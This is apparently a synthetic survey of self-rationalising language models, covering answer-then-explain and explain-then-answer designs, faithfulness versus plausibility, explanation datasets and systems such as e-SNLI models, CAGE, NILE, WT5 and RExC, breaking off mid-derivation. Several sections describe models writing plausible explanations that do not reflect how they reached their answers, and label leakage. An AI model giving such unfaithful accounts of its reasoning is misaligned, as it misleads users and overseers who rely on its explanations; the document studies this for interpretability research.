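# Self-rationalising language models: systems that give an answer and explain it

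## What a self-rationalising model is and how its explanations are judged

A self-rationalising model is a language model that outputs an answer together with an explanation of that answer in ordinary sentences. Researchers also call the explanation a natural language explanation or a free-text rationale. *Few-Shot Self-Rationalization with Natural Language Prompts* (Marasović, Beltagy and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of a trick question, "Which linguist invented the lightbulb?" Explaining that Thomas Edison invented it and was not a linguist gives the person who asked something to check, which the answer "none" alone would not.

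Much of the research uses a task called natural language inference. The model reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" label). Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues trained some of the first self-rationalising models in *e-SNLI* (2018). In one of their examples, the premise is "An adult dressed in black holds a stick" and the hypothesis has the adult walking away "empty-handed". The label is contradiction, and a paid worker wrote the explanation: "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed." A self-rationalising model has to produce both the label and a sentence like that one.

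An extractive rationale would only mark words in the input, here perhaps "holds a stick" and "empty-handed". Extractive rationales are easier to score, since one can count how many of the marked words a person also marked. But the input never states the step that connects the two phrases, that holding a stick takes a hand. Narang, Roberts and colleagues (2020) make the same point in *WT5?!* with a well-known pronoun puzzle, in which a city government denies protesters a permit because "they feared violence". "They" means the government, but the reason is a fact about governments and protests that isn't in the sentence, so highlighting words can't supply it.

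A separate model, trained on human-written explanations, can also write a justification after another model has picked the label. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, point out that nothing makes this justification reflect the first model's reasoning. A self-rationalising model uses one network for both tasks, and Marasović and colleagues call its explanations "arguably more faithful" for that reason. But this argument is weaker than it looks. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, had already noted that a large network could learn to label and to imitate human explanations, and do both well, without sharing any information between the two tasks.

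### Which comes first, the answer or the explanation

Write x for the input, y for the answer and e for the explanation. The probability of an answer and an explanation together splits in two ways:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) · p(e | x, y)  (predict-then-explain)

p(y, e | x) = p(e | x) · p(y | x, e)  (explain-then-predict)

Both lines hold algebraically for any joint distribution, but they describe systems that run differently. A language model writes from left to right, and each word can depend only on the words before it, so the part it writes first cannot depend on the second.

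In predict-then-explain, the model fixes the label before it starts the explanation. This helps it write an explanation that fits the answer, but the explanation cannot change the answer. Nothing in p(e | x, y) requires e to describe how the model arrived at y. Given a different y, the same model, if well trained, will write a fluent defence of that one instead. Narang and colleagues, whose system works in this order, concede that it could "just make up a reasonable-sounding explanation".

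In explain-then-predict, the explanation is part of the model's input when it answers, so it can supply a missing fact or change the answer. Rajani, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, call this order "reasoning" and the reverse order "rationalization". These names make the choice sound more settled than it is, because the term p(y | x, e) still contains the question x, and a model can take its answer straight from the question and ignore the explanation.

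Camburu and colleagues prevented that by predicting the label from the explanation alone, p(y | e). The prediction then depends on the explanation, but not necessarily on the reasoning in it. When they trained a classifier to predict the label from human-written explanations with both sentences hidden, it was right 96.83% of the time, because people phrase contradictions and entailments differently. This is label leakage, where the wording of an explanation reveals the label. A network could reach "contradiction" for a bad reason and still pass the label along by writing a sentence in the style of contradiction explanations. Hiding the input also suits some tasks poorly. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that a model choosing among five answers to a commonsense question scored 68.63% when given only the human explanation and 80.84% when also given the question.

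In chain-of-thought reasoning, a prompted model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. This is explain-then-predict without the special training. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) still treats it as a separate form of explanation, alongside highlights and natural language explanations.

### Plausible, faithful, simulatable

Neither order guarantees that the explanation is true of the model, so researchers distinguish plausibility from faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

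An explanation can convince readers without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. In the inference data that Camburu and colleagues used, the word "sleeping" appears mostly in hypotheses that contradict their premise. Suppose a model has learned only this pattern and labels every hypothesis containing "sleeping" a contradiction, without using the premise. Given the premise "A man is cycling through a park" and the hypothesis "A man is sleeping", it answers "contradiction" and explains that a man cannot cycle and sleep at the same time. Readers would accept this explanation, but it is false as an account of the model, which would still answer "contradiction" if the premise described a man lying on a bench with his eyes shut. The faithful explanation would be that the hypothesis contains the word "sleeping", which most people would consider a terrible reason.

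Readers cannot detect an unfaithful explanation by reading more carefully. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should not be used to measure faithfulness, because a person who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They warn that a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation, may mistake that explanation for the model's real grounds. They also think no explanation can be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they propose measuring faithfulness by degree rather than as a yes or no. The formal tests researchers have built since then examine the model's behaviour and do not use human raters.

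Simulatability sits awkwardly between the two. It measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's output:

simulatability = (observer's accuracy given x and e) − (observer's accuracy given x alone)

If an observer guesses the model's answers correctly 70% of the time from the inputs alone, and 85% of the time with the explanations added, the score is 15 percentage points. The score can be negative if the explanations mislead the observer. The observer may be a person or a second trained model. The observer tries to guess the answer the model gave, right or wrong, although Wiegreffe and colleagues used a variant that scores the observer against the correct answer.

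The explanation that scores best on simulatability is the answer itself, so a high score is compatible with pure label leakage. *FRAME* (Chan, Nie and colleagues, 2022) uses the predicted label as a reference explanation, which is a reasonable way to check a metric because a sound one should score no explanation higher. *FRAME* also notes that when the observer is another model, simulatability assumes that the two models reason alike.

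Usefulness to the user is a separate criterion, which Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate with a thought experiment. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would have no connection to how the system reached its answers.

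### The datasets and their flaws

Researchers train and test these models on a few collections of explanations, and flaws in those collections affect most of the results.

**e-SNLI** adds explanations to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus of about 570,000 sentence pairs. Camburu and colleagues hired 6,325 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and wrote an explanation using at least half of those words. The team graded 1,000 explanations by hand and found an error rate of 9.62% overall and 19.55% for entailment, where workers tended to give only part of the reason or repeat the hypothesis. Workers also used templates that pasted the two sentences together, and the team had 11% of the explanations rewritten.

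**CoS-E** (Common Sense Explanations) covers CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. Rajani and colleagues collected one explanation per question, again from Mechanical Turk workers who already knew the right answer. Questions have three choices in the first version and five in the later one, v1.11. The quality of the explanations is poor. In one example found by Narang and colleagues, the question is what boys have that puts little Sarah off kissing them, the answer is "cooties", and the explanation is "american horror comedy film directed". Their raters judged that the human-written explanations supported the answers in 16% of cases for CoS-E and 78% for e-SNLI. Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, classified all 1,221 explanations in the v1.11 development set and found that 88.45% added no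 background knowledge, and that about half of those leaked the answer.

**ECQA**, the replacement for CoS-E, contains new explanations that Aggarwal and colleagues (2021) collected for the CommonsenseQA questions. Each explains why the right choice is right and why each of the others is wrong. *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (2021) compares the two datasets on a question about what a cat can do, given that it can't talk. The answer is "meow". CoS-E's explanation is "the cat is a small carnivorous mammal", and ECQA's is "A cat can meow but cannot see the king" (the king is one of the wrong options).

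In a sample of 120 questions, Sun and colleagues' raters found background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA explanations and 30.0% of CoS-E explanations. They also judged that 83.3% of the ECQA explanations gave the answer away. This doesn't harm human readers, but a model that learns from the explanations can use it as a shortcut, especially because ECQA always discusses the correct option first. Some of the questions also have more than one good answer. Marasović and colleagues normally had raters pick the right answer before judging an explanation, but they dropped that step for ECQA because they could not teach crowdworkers to choose among several likely answers.

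In **ComVE**, also known as SenseMaking (Wang and colleagues, 2019), the model sees two sentences and picks the one that makes no sense. People choose correctly 99.1% of the time, according to *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (2024). The human-written explanations are short. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) reproduces several in a prompt, including "A desk can not fit in a oven" and "Lemons are yellow fruits". Many read as little more than a denial of the nonsensical sentence, so a model could score fairly well by learning to negate it.

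The task in **SBIC**, the Social Bias Inference Corpus of Sap and colleagues (2020), is to decide whether a social media post is offensive. Its explanations are the least natural of these datasets. Annotators recorded which group a post targets and what stereotype it implies, and Marasović and colleagues used rules to turn those records into sentences such as "This post is offensive because it implies that women can't drive." Inoffensive posts, which are half of the task, have nothing to explain, and all get one fixed sentence saying that the post implies nothing offensive. Every explanation therefore states the label outright.

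The workers who wrote the explanations in e-SNLI and CoS-E were given an answer and asked to justify it. A model that learns to imitate their explanations, even perfectly, learns to write plausible justifications for a given conclusion, which has no bearing on what happens inside the model.

### Putting a number on plausibility

The usual human rating comes from *e-ViL* (Kayser et al., 2021), a benchmark for models that answer questions about images. A rater first solves the task, and the researchers discard the rating if the rater gets it wrong. The rater then judges whether the explanation justifies the answer, choosing "yes" (1), "weak yes" (2/3), "weak no" (1/3) or "no" (0). Three people rate each explanation and the score is their average, so one "yes", one "weak yes" and one "weak no" give 2/3, or about 67 out of 100. Raters also judge the human-written explanation for the same item,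 without knowing which one the model wrote.

Human explanations averaged 79.3 out of 100 across the three image datasets in *e-ViL*, and 76 across the four text datasets (e-SNLI, ECQA, ComVE and SBIC) that Marasović and colleagues scored on the same scale. A model that scores in the low seventies is therefore close to the human explanations it learned from.

The e-ViL explanation score covers only items that the model answered correctly. Kayser and colleagues assume, as a simplification, that an explanation for a wrong answer is always wrong too. To prevent a model from scoring well just by explaining a few easy cases well, they also report the explanation score multiplied by task accuracy. On an image version of e-SNLI, their own model scored 68.9 for explanations and 79.5% for accuracy, which gives 54.8 overall. This scoring gives no credit to an explanation that accurately describes how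 the model reached a wrong answer, even though mistakes are where a user most needs to know what the model was doing.

Human raters are slow and expensive, so many papers report automatic scores that compare the generated explanation with a human-written reference. METEOR counts matching words, including synonyms and words with the same stem. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the words in context, so a close paraphrase can score well. Both scores depend on similarity to the reference, but a good explanation often doesn't resemble it. Kayser and colleagues give the example of explaining why a girl in a picture is happy. One explanation could be that she is smiling broadly and another that her team has just scored, and the two have almost no words in common.

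Kayser and colleagues checked ten automatic metrics against human ratings of 3,566 generated explanations. BERTScore did best, with a rank correlation of 0.293 (1 would be perfect agreement), followed by METEOR at 0.288. On questions about film scenes, where explanations are more speculative, the correlations fell to 0.138 and 0.113. These results are for tasks involving images, and the numbers for pure text could differ, but the available text evidence points the same way. Camburu and colleagues' predict-then-explain model scored 22.40 on BLEU, an older word-matching metric, almost the same as the 22.51 for human explanations scored against each other. But when they read the model's explanations for items it had labelled correctly, about 35% were right.

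BERTScore has another problem in the few-shot results of Marasović and colleagues, who use it as their automatic measure of explanation quality and assign zero whenever the answer is wrong. They compared eight prompt wordings on e-SNLI, with accuracies from 40.7% to 75.0%, and the reported BERTScore was almost exactly nine-tenths of the accuracy each time. The differences in BERTScore between prompts therefore mainly reflect how often the model got the label right, rather than how good its explanations were.

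## Training on human-written explanations, 2018 to 2020

Researchers training models on e-SNLI and CoS-E had to decide how to connect the explanation to the answer. One network could produce both, or one could write the explanation and a second could predict the answer from it, with or without the original question. Between 2018 and 2020, four teams each tried a different arrangement, and most of the field eventually adopted the simplest one.

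### The first e-SNLI models

Camburu and colleagues built on InferSent, an existing classifier for sentence pairs, and left it as it was except for a new part that writes explanations. InferSent uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word, to turn the premise into a vector u and the hypothesis into a vector v. It combines them into one longer vector:

f = [u, v, |u − v|, u ⊙ v]

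Here |u − v| is the size of the difference at each position, and u ⊙ v is the product at each position. A small classifier maps f to one of the three labels.

In the predict-then-explain version, another LSTM writes the explanation one word at a time. It receives f at every step, and its first word is the label. During training this is the correct label, and at test time it is whatever the classifier predicted. Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

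L = α · L_label + (1 − α) · L_explanation

Both losses are negative log-likelihoods, which are large when the model gives a low probability to the right label or the right next word. The explanation loss is a sum over every word, so it is much bigger than the label loss, and α corrects for the difference. The team tried values from 0.1 to 0.9 and kept 0.6 because it gave the best label accuracy on the validation data.

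Generating explanations barely changed the model's accuracy. InferSent alone averaged 84.01% over five training runs and the explaining version averaged 83.96%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. But only about 35% of the explanations were right for pairs it labelled correctly, and some of the wrong ones were close to nonsense. For example, given a premise about firefighters leaving a subway station and a hypothesis that they were fighting a fire inside it, the model answered "contradiction" and explained that they "can not be putting out a fire station and putting out a fire" at once.

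For explain-then-predict, the team removed the classifier, set α to 0, and trained the network only to write explanations. A separate network then predicted the label from the explanation. The better of two versions used attention, which lets the network weigh individual words of the premise and hypothesis as it writes. Of its explanations, 64.27% were correct, against 49.8% without attention. With this order, label accuracy fell by 2.3 points to 81.71%.

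Camburu and colleagues concluded that when the explain-then-predict model gets a label right, there is more reason to trust that it did so for the right reasons. They had some evidence for this. A network given only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right by exploiting patterns such as the one with "sleeping", but it wrote fewer than 7 correct explanations. A model that writes correct explanations has therefore probably used the premise. But this is evidence about the network that writes the explanation. A different network predicts the label, and it could be relying on label leakage.

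The network also seems to have learned something about sentences in general from the explanations. When the team reused its sentence vectors on ten other language tasks, the vectors did significantly better than plain InferSent's on four and significantly worse on one. A control network, which learned to reproduce the two sentences instead of explaining them, did significantly worse on six. The ability to explain carried over less well. On MultiNLI, an inference dataset with many kinds of speech and writing, the model labelled 57.16% of the pairs correctly without further training, but only 1.92% of its explanations for those pairs were right.

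### CAGE: explanations as extra input

Rajani and colleagues cared more about accuracy. They wanted to know whether a generated explanation could help a classifier answer commonsense questions. Their system, CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanations), has two parts, which both start from models already trained on large amounts of text.

The first part is GPT, an early language model from OpenAI. Its input is the question, the answer choices and the words "commonsense says". For the question about what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, the input ends like this:

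`have fun, tasty, or indigestion? commonsense says`

GPT then learns to continue with the explanation a person wrote. If C is this input and e₁, e₂, … are the words of the human explanation, training maximises

Σᵢ log P(eᵢ | C, e₁, …, eᵢ₋₁)

C does not mark the correct answer, so GPT can also write explanations for new questions. The second part is BERT, a pretrained model that many researchers used for classification. BERT takes the question, GPT's explanation and one answer choice as input, and scores that choice. It does this for each choice and selects the one with the highest score. The classifier in the e-SNLI pipeline, by contrast, receives only the explanation.

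On the first version of CommonsenseQA, with three choices per question, BERT alone scored 63.8% on the development set and CAGE scored 72.6%. This 8.8-point gain is the largest that any of these early systems got from explaining. Accuracy reached 89.8% when the classifier had human explanations at test time as well as in training, but that figure is only an upper limit because the people who wrote the explanations knew the answers.

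The gain vanished on the harder version with five choices, where CAGE scored 55.7% and BERT alone scored 56.7%. Rajani and colleagues found cases where the explanation contained the right answer but BERT still chose another. One question asked where to store spare linens near your socks. GPT wrote that a dresser drawer was the only place for linens, but BERT did not pick "dresser drawers". Rajani and colleagues suspected that joining the explanation to the question was too weak a way to use it. The poor human explanations in v1.11 may also have lowered the score. But they were of some use, because a BERT model that saw them only during training scored 58.2%.

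BERT's answers depended on the content of the explanations. When the team replaced 50 of them with misleading ones, accuracy fell from 60% to 30%, below the baseline's 50%. So an explanation that comes before the answer can also reduce accuracy, and a system like CAGE needs an explanation writer that is right fairly often.

Rajani and colleagues also tested the reverse order, giving GPT the answer followed by "because". Its explanations were often identical to the ones it wrote without the answer, or differed only in word order or in which answer choice they mentioned. People who read only the explanation guessed the system's answer 42% of the time in both cases. With the human explanations, they guessed the annotators' answer only 52% of the time.

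The team then used GPT's explanations on two other commonsense datasets without training GPT on either. Accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6% on SWAG, where the model chooses what happens next in a video, and from 89.8% to 89.5% on Story Cloze, where it chooses the ending of a story.

### NILE: one explanation for every possible answer

Kumar and Talukdar (2020), in *NILE*, argued that the explain-then-predict model for e-SNLI only appears to explain first. Because the wording of the human explanations reveals the label, they reasoned, a network that imitates them must select a label, at least implicitly, before it generates an explanation, as in predict-then-explain.

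Their alternative, NILE, writes an explanation for every label and then chooses among them. It uses three copies of GPT-2, a successor to GPT, in the version with about 345 million parameters. One copy trains only on explanations of entailment, one only on those of contradiction and one only on those of neutral pairs. The loss counts only the words of the explanation. Each copy then writes an explanation for every pair, including pairs for which its label is wrong. If the premise is about a dog and the hypothesis about a cat, the entailment copy may have to write something like "A dog is a cat".

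A classifier built on RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, then scores the three explanations. In the simplest design it scores each one separately:

score(label) = W · F(premise, hypothesis, explanation for that label)

F is RoBERTa's representation of the text, and W is a set of learned weights. The classifier trains with the standard classification loss, and at test time it picks the label with the highest score. A second design also counts evidence against an explanation, so a clearly false argument for entailment raises the score for contradiction.

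Because RoBERTa receives the premise and hypothesis along with the explanation, it could ignore what the explanation says. It could recognise an entailment explanation by its style, then use only the premise and hypothesis to classify whether the pair is an entailment. To prevent this, Kumar and Talukdar added training examples in which the explanation had the right style but belonged to a different pair, and trained the classifier to score the pair's own explanation higher.

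They then tested whether this had worked by swapping each explanation for a random one with the same label. Accuracy on the development set fell from 91.3% to 35.3%, about what guessing among three labels would give. Without the extra training examples, it fell only from 91.6% to 88.1%, so that version's labels had hardly depended on the explanations, a problem that could not be seen from its original accuracy.

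The drop to 35.3% is less impressive than it looks, because NILE had trained on almost exactly this test. A classifier that still used the loophole, but also checked whether the explanation mentioned the same people and objects as the premise, would show a similar drop. Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that other shortcuts may remain. They claim that the design makes it possible to find such shortcuts, which seems right.

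On SNLI, which both systems were trained on, NILE was slightly less accurate than the same RoBERTa model without explanations. It scored 90.7% to 90.9% on the test set, depending on the design, and RoBERTa alone scored 91.49%. When the classifier saw only the explanations, the best design scored 88.11%. The gap between NILE and RoBERTa was larger on MultiNLI, which neither system was trained on. NILE scored about 73% there, and RoBERTa alone scored 79.29%.

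Human ratings could not show what NILE gained from using explanations to choose the label. Kumar and Talukdar compared it with a version in which RoBERTa picks the label without seeing any explanation, and the GPT-2 copy for that label then supplies one. Five raters accepted an average of 82.4 out of 100 explanations from NILE and 81.4 from the other version. Both systems take their explanations from the same three GPT-2 copies, so readers see nearly the same text whether or not it influenced the label.

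The ratings are also hard to compare between papers. Kumar and Talukdar rebuilt the explain-then-predict model with their own components, and their raters accepted 92% of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs. Camburu and colleagues had accepted 64% for the original. The rebuilt model used GPT-2, which writes better than the original's small LSTM, but the raters were different too. Camburu and colleagues graded the explanations themselves and gave partial credit, while Kumar and Talukdar's raters were not language experts and answered yes or no.

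NILE uses a separate model to write explanations for each label, which suits tasks with a few fixed labels. This is impractical for CommonsenseQA, where the answer options change with every question. Wiegreffe and colleagues counted 6,387 different answer options in the first version, which has only 7,610 training questions.

### WT5: one model and one string of text

Narang and colleagues did away with the separate parts. They started from T5, a Google language model that treats every task as turning one piece of text into another, and trained it to write the label and the explanation as a single string. The name WT5 is short for "Why, T5?". In this format, the example of the cyclist from earlier becomes:

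- **Input:** `explain nli hypothesis: A man is sleeping premise: A man is cycling through a park`
- **Target:** `contradiction explanation: A man cannot cycle and sleep at the same time`

The abbreviation "nli" tells the model which task it is doing. For film reviews the input starts with "explain sentiment:" and a target might be "negative explanation: the acting was terrible". If the word "explain" is missing from the input, the target is the label alone:

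- **Input:** `nli hypothesis: A man is sleeping premise: A man is cycling through a park`
- **Target:** `contradiction`

Narang and colleagues could therefore mix examples with and without explanations in the same training run. The model learned the task from all the examples, and learned to add an explanation when the input began with "explain". At test time, the researchers put "explain" in front of every input.

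The loss is the one T5 uses for everything else. With x as the input and t₁, t₂, … as the pieces of the target string, training minimises

−Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

WT5 generates the label first and then the explanation in a single string, which makes it a predict-then-explain model. It has no α to balance the label against the explanation.

The team trained two models, Base with about 220 million parameters and a larger one with about 11 billion. On e-SNLI, the larger model labelled 92.3% of pairs correctly, compared with 91.6% for the best earlier system. On CoS-E v1.11, it scored 82.7%, one point below the best earlier system, while Base scored only 59.4%. Size mattered far more for commonsense questions than for inference, where Base already scored 90.9%.

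Five people rated each of 100 explanations per dataset, and an explanation passed if most of them said it supported the predicted label. On e-SNLI, 90% of the large model's explanations passed, compared with 78% of the human-written ones. On CoS-E, the figures were 30% and 16%. These are the first results in which a model's explanations were rated higher than the human-written ones it had learned from, although the human-written explanations in CoS-E were rated poorly.

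Narang and colleagues warned that the model could make up a reasonable-sounding explanation. Raters judged only whether the explanation supported the label, so the warning applies just as much to the 90% of explanations that passed. Narang and colleagues called their method "only a surface-level improvement of interpretability" and compared the model to people, who also give reasons that may not be the real ones.

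### Explaining with fewer examples and on new datasets

Because training no longer required an explanation for every label, Narang and colleagues could remove most of the explanations from the training data while keeping all the labels. With only 100 e-SNLI explanations left, the large model's accuracy hardly changed. Its explanations matched the human references less closely than before, but still more closely than those of Camburu and colleagues' models, which had trained on the full set. On CoS-E, neither accuracy nor explanation quality changed noticeably, which may only mean that the model learned little even from the full set of explanations.

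The same method did not work for extractive rationales. When Narang and colleagues trained the model to copy out the passages of a film review that supported its label, they got reasonable results with 1,000 annotated reviews but almost none with 100.

The large WT5 model could also transfer explanations from one dataset to another. After training on e-SNLI with explanations and on MultiNLI with labels only, it generated explanations for MultiNLI, and raters accepted 82% of them. The model from two years earlier had scored only 1.92%, but it had never seen any MultiNLI data, while WT5 had trained on its labels. For transfer from one set of film reviews to another, raters accepted 94% of WT5's explanations.

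Moving from e-SNLI to CommonsenseQA took more effort. The team presented the commonsense questions as inference problems by relabelling the question as a "premise", and added a list of three answer choices to the e-SNLI inputs. The model learned to explain the commonsense questions only when both changes were made, and it then produced an explanation for most of them. The examples in the paper are hand-picked and range from useful to empty. Asked where to get a bass fiddle, the model answered "music store" and explained that a bass fiddle is an instrument.

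### One model or two

Narang and colleagues mostly compared WT5 with the best earlier systems, so their results don't show what explaining cost. The nearest thing to a direct comparison is on MultiRC, a reading task with extractive rationales, where the large model scored 86.6 and T5 of the same size without explanations had scored 87.6. Wiegreffe and colleagues filled the gap with T5-Base. They trained one version to give only the answer, a joint version in the WT5 format, and a pipeline in which one T5 writes the explanation and another answers from it without seeing the question. The pipeline has twice as many parameters as the joint model. Their accuracies, in per cent, were:

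| Dataset | Answer only | Joint model | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 90.95 | 90.81 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 (three choices) | 69.16 | 64.84 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 (five choices) | 61.75 | 55.61 | 45.45 |

Generating explanations barely reduced the joint model's accuracy on natural language inference, but reduced it by 4 to 6 points on commonsense questions. The pipeline's accuracy fell by about 16 points on both versions of CoS-E.

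Researchers had good reasons to like pipelines, which had worked well for tasks where the evidence is a passage of the input. For example, the words "the acting was terrible" are enough to tell that a film review is negative. If the classifier sees only those words, it must have based its answer on them, and no further test is needed. A pipeline depends on the rationale being sufficient, meaning that one can answer correctly from it alone. For some extraction tasks, people can do this from the highlighted words.

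A commonsense explanation is usually not enough to identify the answer without the question, because its author wrote it to go with the question. In CoS-E, the explanation for the hamburger question is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." The pipeline's second model gets this sentence and the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion", but not the question. This is why Wiegreffe and colleagues found that adding the question raised accuracy by 12 points on the five-choice questions, even with human-written explanations. On CoS-E v1.0 the gap was smaller, with 84.84% accuracy from the explanation alone and 90.42% with the question added. On e-SNLI it was only about one point, probably because the instructions asked workers to write explanations that made sense on their own.

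The pipeline does worse than the joint model only partly because its classifier can't see the question. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave the same classifier the joint model's explanations, still without the question, its accuracy on CoS-E v1.0 rose from 53.47% to 62.00%, close to the joint model's 64.84%. So the pipeline's explanations were worse. The T5 that wrote them had never trained on answers, yet it had to work out the answer in order to explain it, and any mistake it made was passed to the classifier. Wiegreffe and colleagues take this as a sign that training on labels improves explanations. Some of the difference could also be label leakage, since the joint model writes its answer before its explanation and can repeat it there.

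This seems to conflict with CAGE, which also explained first and gained almost 9 points on the same three-choice questions. The fact that CAGE's classifier could see the question can't fully explain the difference. When Wiegreffe and colleagues gave a classifier both the question and the pipeline's explanation, it scored 12 points lower than a classifier given the question alone. The difference probably has more to do with the classifiers' training data. Wiegreffe and colleagues trained theirs on human explanations, which were written to support the right answer, so it saw few examples of misleading ones. CAGE's BERT trained on GPT's explanations, including the mistaken ones, and could learn when to disregard them. BERT's baseline was also about 5 points lower than T5's, which left more room for improvement.

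### The standard in 2020

Wiegreffe and colleagues described joint models as the most common approach to free-text explanation. These models were easy to train, needed only one network, wrote fluently, and were more accurate than pipelines. Nothing in their design guaranteed that the explanation was connected to the answer, so Wiegreffe and colleagues tested for a connection. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020), Hase, Zhang and colleagues complained that researchers had until then judged explanations by how closely they resembled human ones, which does not show whether the explanations support what the model does.

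Researchers still use the WT5 recipe. Chan and colleagues used joint models based on T5 in their 2022 work on metrics. In *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-Large with the same "explain nli" prefix and tested it on 19 datasets not used in its training. Sun still has T5 write the label and then the reason.

The main cost in 2020 was paying people to write explanations. e-SNLI has about 549,000 training examples with explanations, and CoS-E has between 7,610 and 9,741, depending on the version. The experiment with 100 explanations suggested that far fewer might be enough. But it used an 11-billion-parameter model and kept the labels for all training examples, so it left open whether a model could learn to answer and explain when both labels and explanations were scarce.

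## Building external knowledge into the model: RExC, 2021 to 2022

WT5's explanation for why a music store is the place to get a bass fiddle was that a bass fiddle is an instrument. It left out the connecting fact that music stores sell instruments. The human-written explanations in CoS-E mostly leave out such facts too, so a model trained to imitate them will rarely learn to supply any. Some researchers therefore took the missing facts from an outside source and fed them to the model, an approach called knowledge grounding.

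### An early attempt with images

In *Natural Language Rationales with Full-Stack Visual Reasoning* (2020), Marasović, Bhagavatula and colleagues tried this on questions about pictures. One of their tasks was visual commonsense reasoning (VCR), which Zellers and colleagues introduced in *From Recognition to Cognition* (2018). The model answers a question about a scene and gives a reason for its answer. In one scene, a man in a restaurant points at the person next to him while a waitress brings food. He is telling the waitress who ordered the pancakes, but the picture shows only the pointing, so the viewer has to infer his intention.

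The team started with a small GPT-2, which could not process images, and added information about the picture to its input. One version received a list of objects, and another received the main activity and its participants. A third received the output of VisualCOMET, a model that takes an image and predicts what happened before, what will happen next and what the people in it intend.

Raters then judged whether each explanation supported the answer. On VCR they accepted 53.1% of the explanations from the text-only GPT-2, 60.9% of those written with VisualCOMET's guesses, and 87.2% of the human ones. Raters who did not look at the picture accepted 70.6% of the text-only explanations. The useful kind of knowledge depended on the task. VisualCOMET helped less when the model had to explain why a picture contradicts a sentence, raising acceptance from 46.9% to 53.8%, while information about the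 objects in the picture raised it to 61.0%.

Marasović and colleagues always gave GPT-2 the correct answer, so their experiments don't show whether the added knowledge would also help a model answer. They suggested combining answering and explaining, and expected explain-then-predict to suit commonsense questions best because the input doesn't contain the facts needed to answer them.

### RExC in five steps

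Majumder, Camburu and colleagues (2022) introduced a model called RExC in *Knowledge-Grounded Self-Rationalization via Extractive and Natural Language Explanations*. RExC uses outside knowledge both to write an explanation and to predict an answer. Their running example is an inference problem with the premise "Two men are competing in a bicycle race" and the hypothesis "People are riding bikes". The premise entails the hypothesis, but recognising this requires knowing that men are people and that a bicycle race involves riding bikes.

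RExC first selects the important words of the input, called the extractive rationale. Here they are "men", "people", "bicycle race" and "riding bikes". Each input word has a variable z, which is 1 if RExC selects the word and 0 if it doesn't. The model has no labels showing which words to select, so it has to learn this from how good its answers and explanations are. This is awkward for a neural network, which learns by making small adjustments, because z can only be 0 or 1.

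Majumder and colleagues solve this with a probability distribution called HardKuma, short for "hard Kumaraswamy", which Bastings and colleagues had used for the same purpose in 2019. For each word, the network outputs two numbers, a and b. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and computes

k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

z = min(1, max(0, l + (r − l) · k))

The first line gives a number k between 0 and 1, and a and b determine whether it tends to be high or low. The second line stretches the range slightly, so that it runs from l to r, then sets anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1. If l is −0.1 and r is 1.1, a k of 0.95 becomes 1.04 and is set to 1, while a k of 0.05 becomes −0.04 and is set to 0. Many draws therefore give a z of exactly 0 or 1, but between those values z still changes smoothly with a and b, so training can adjust them.

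In the second step, RExC sends each selected phrase to a knowledge model. For text this is COMET, a language model that generates commonsense statements about a given phrase. Majumder and colleagues trained their own substitute for COMET, which splits text into the same units as the rest of RExC and predicts commonsense statements almost as well as the original. The example in their conference slides lists "bicycle race requires bikes", "race requires riding bikes", "bicycle race needs helmet" and "men are people" for "bicycle race" and the other phrases. The knowledge model is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the rest of RExC trains. But RExC passes the phrases to it as vectors instead of words, so the training signal can still travel back through it and improve the choice of phrases.

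The third step uses a second set of HardKuma variables to select among the snippets. The helmet is irrelevant here, so this step keeps "bicycle race requires bikes" and "men are people". In the fourth step, a copy of BART, a pretrained language model, receives the two sentences and the selected snippets and writes the explanation, "Competing in a bicycle race requires men riding bikes". Finally, a single layer predicts the label from the explanation and the original input.

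This makes RExC an explain-then-predict model that still has access to the question, like CAGE. But RExC's last layer, which predicts the answer, receives the internal vector from which BART writes the explanation, whereas CAGE's classifier read the explanation's words. RExC also handles the snippets as vectors throughout, and turns them into sentences only when a user wants to see them.

### What the training rewards

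RExC trains on correct answers and human-written explanations. Ideally it would maximise log p(y, e | x), the log-probability of the right answer and explanation given the input. But that probability depends on which words RExC selects, and an exact calculation would have to add up every possible selection. The bicycle example has only 12 words and already allows 4,096 selections. So the team maximised a lower bound, which is the average log-probability over random selections:

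E = average over z of log p(y, e | x, z) ≤ log p(y, e | x)

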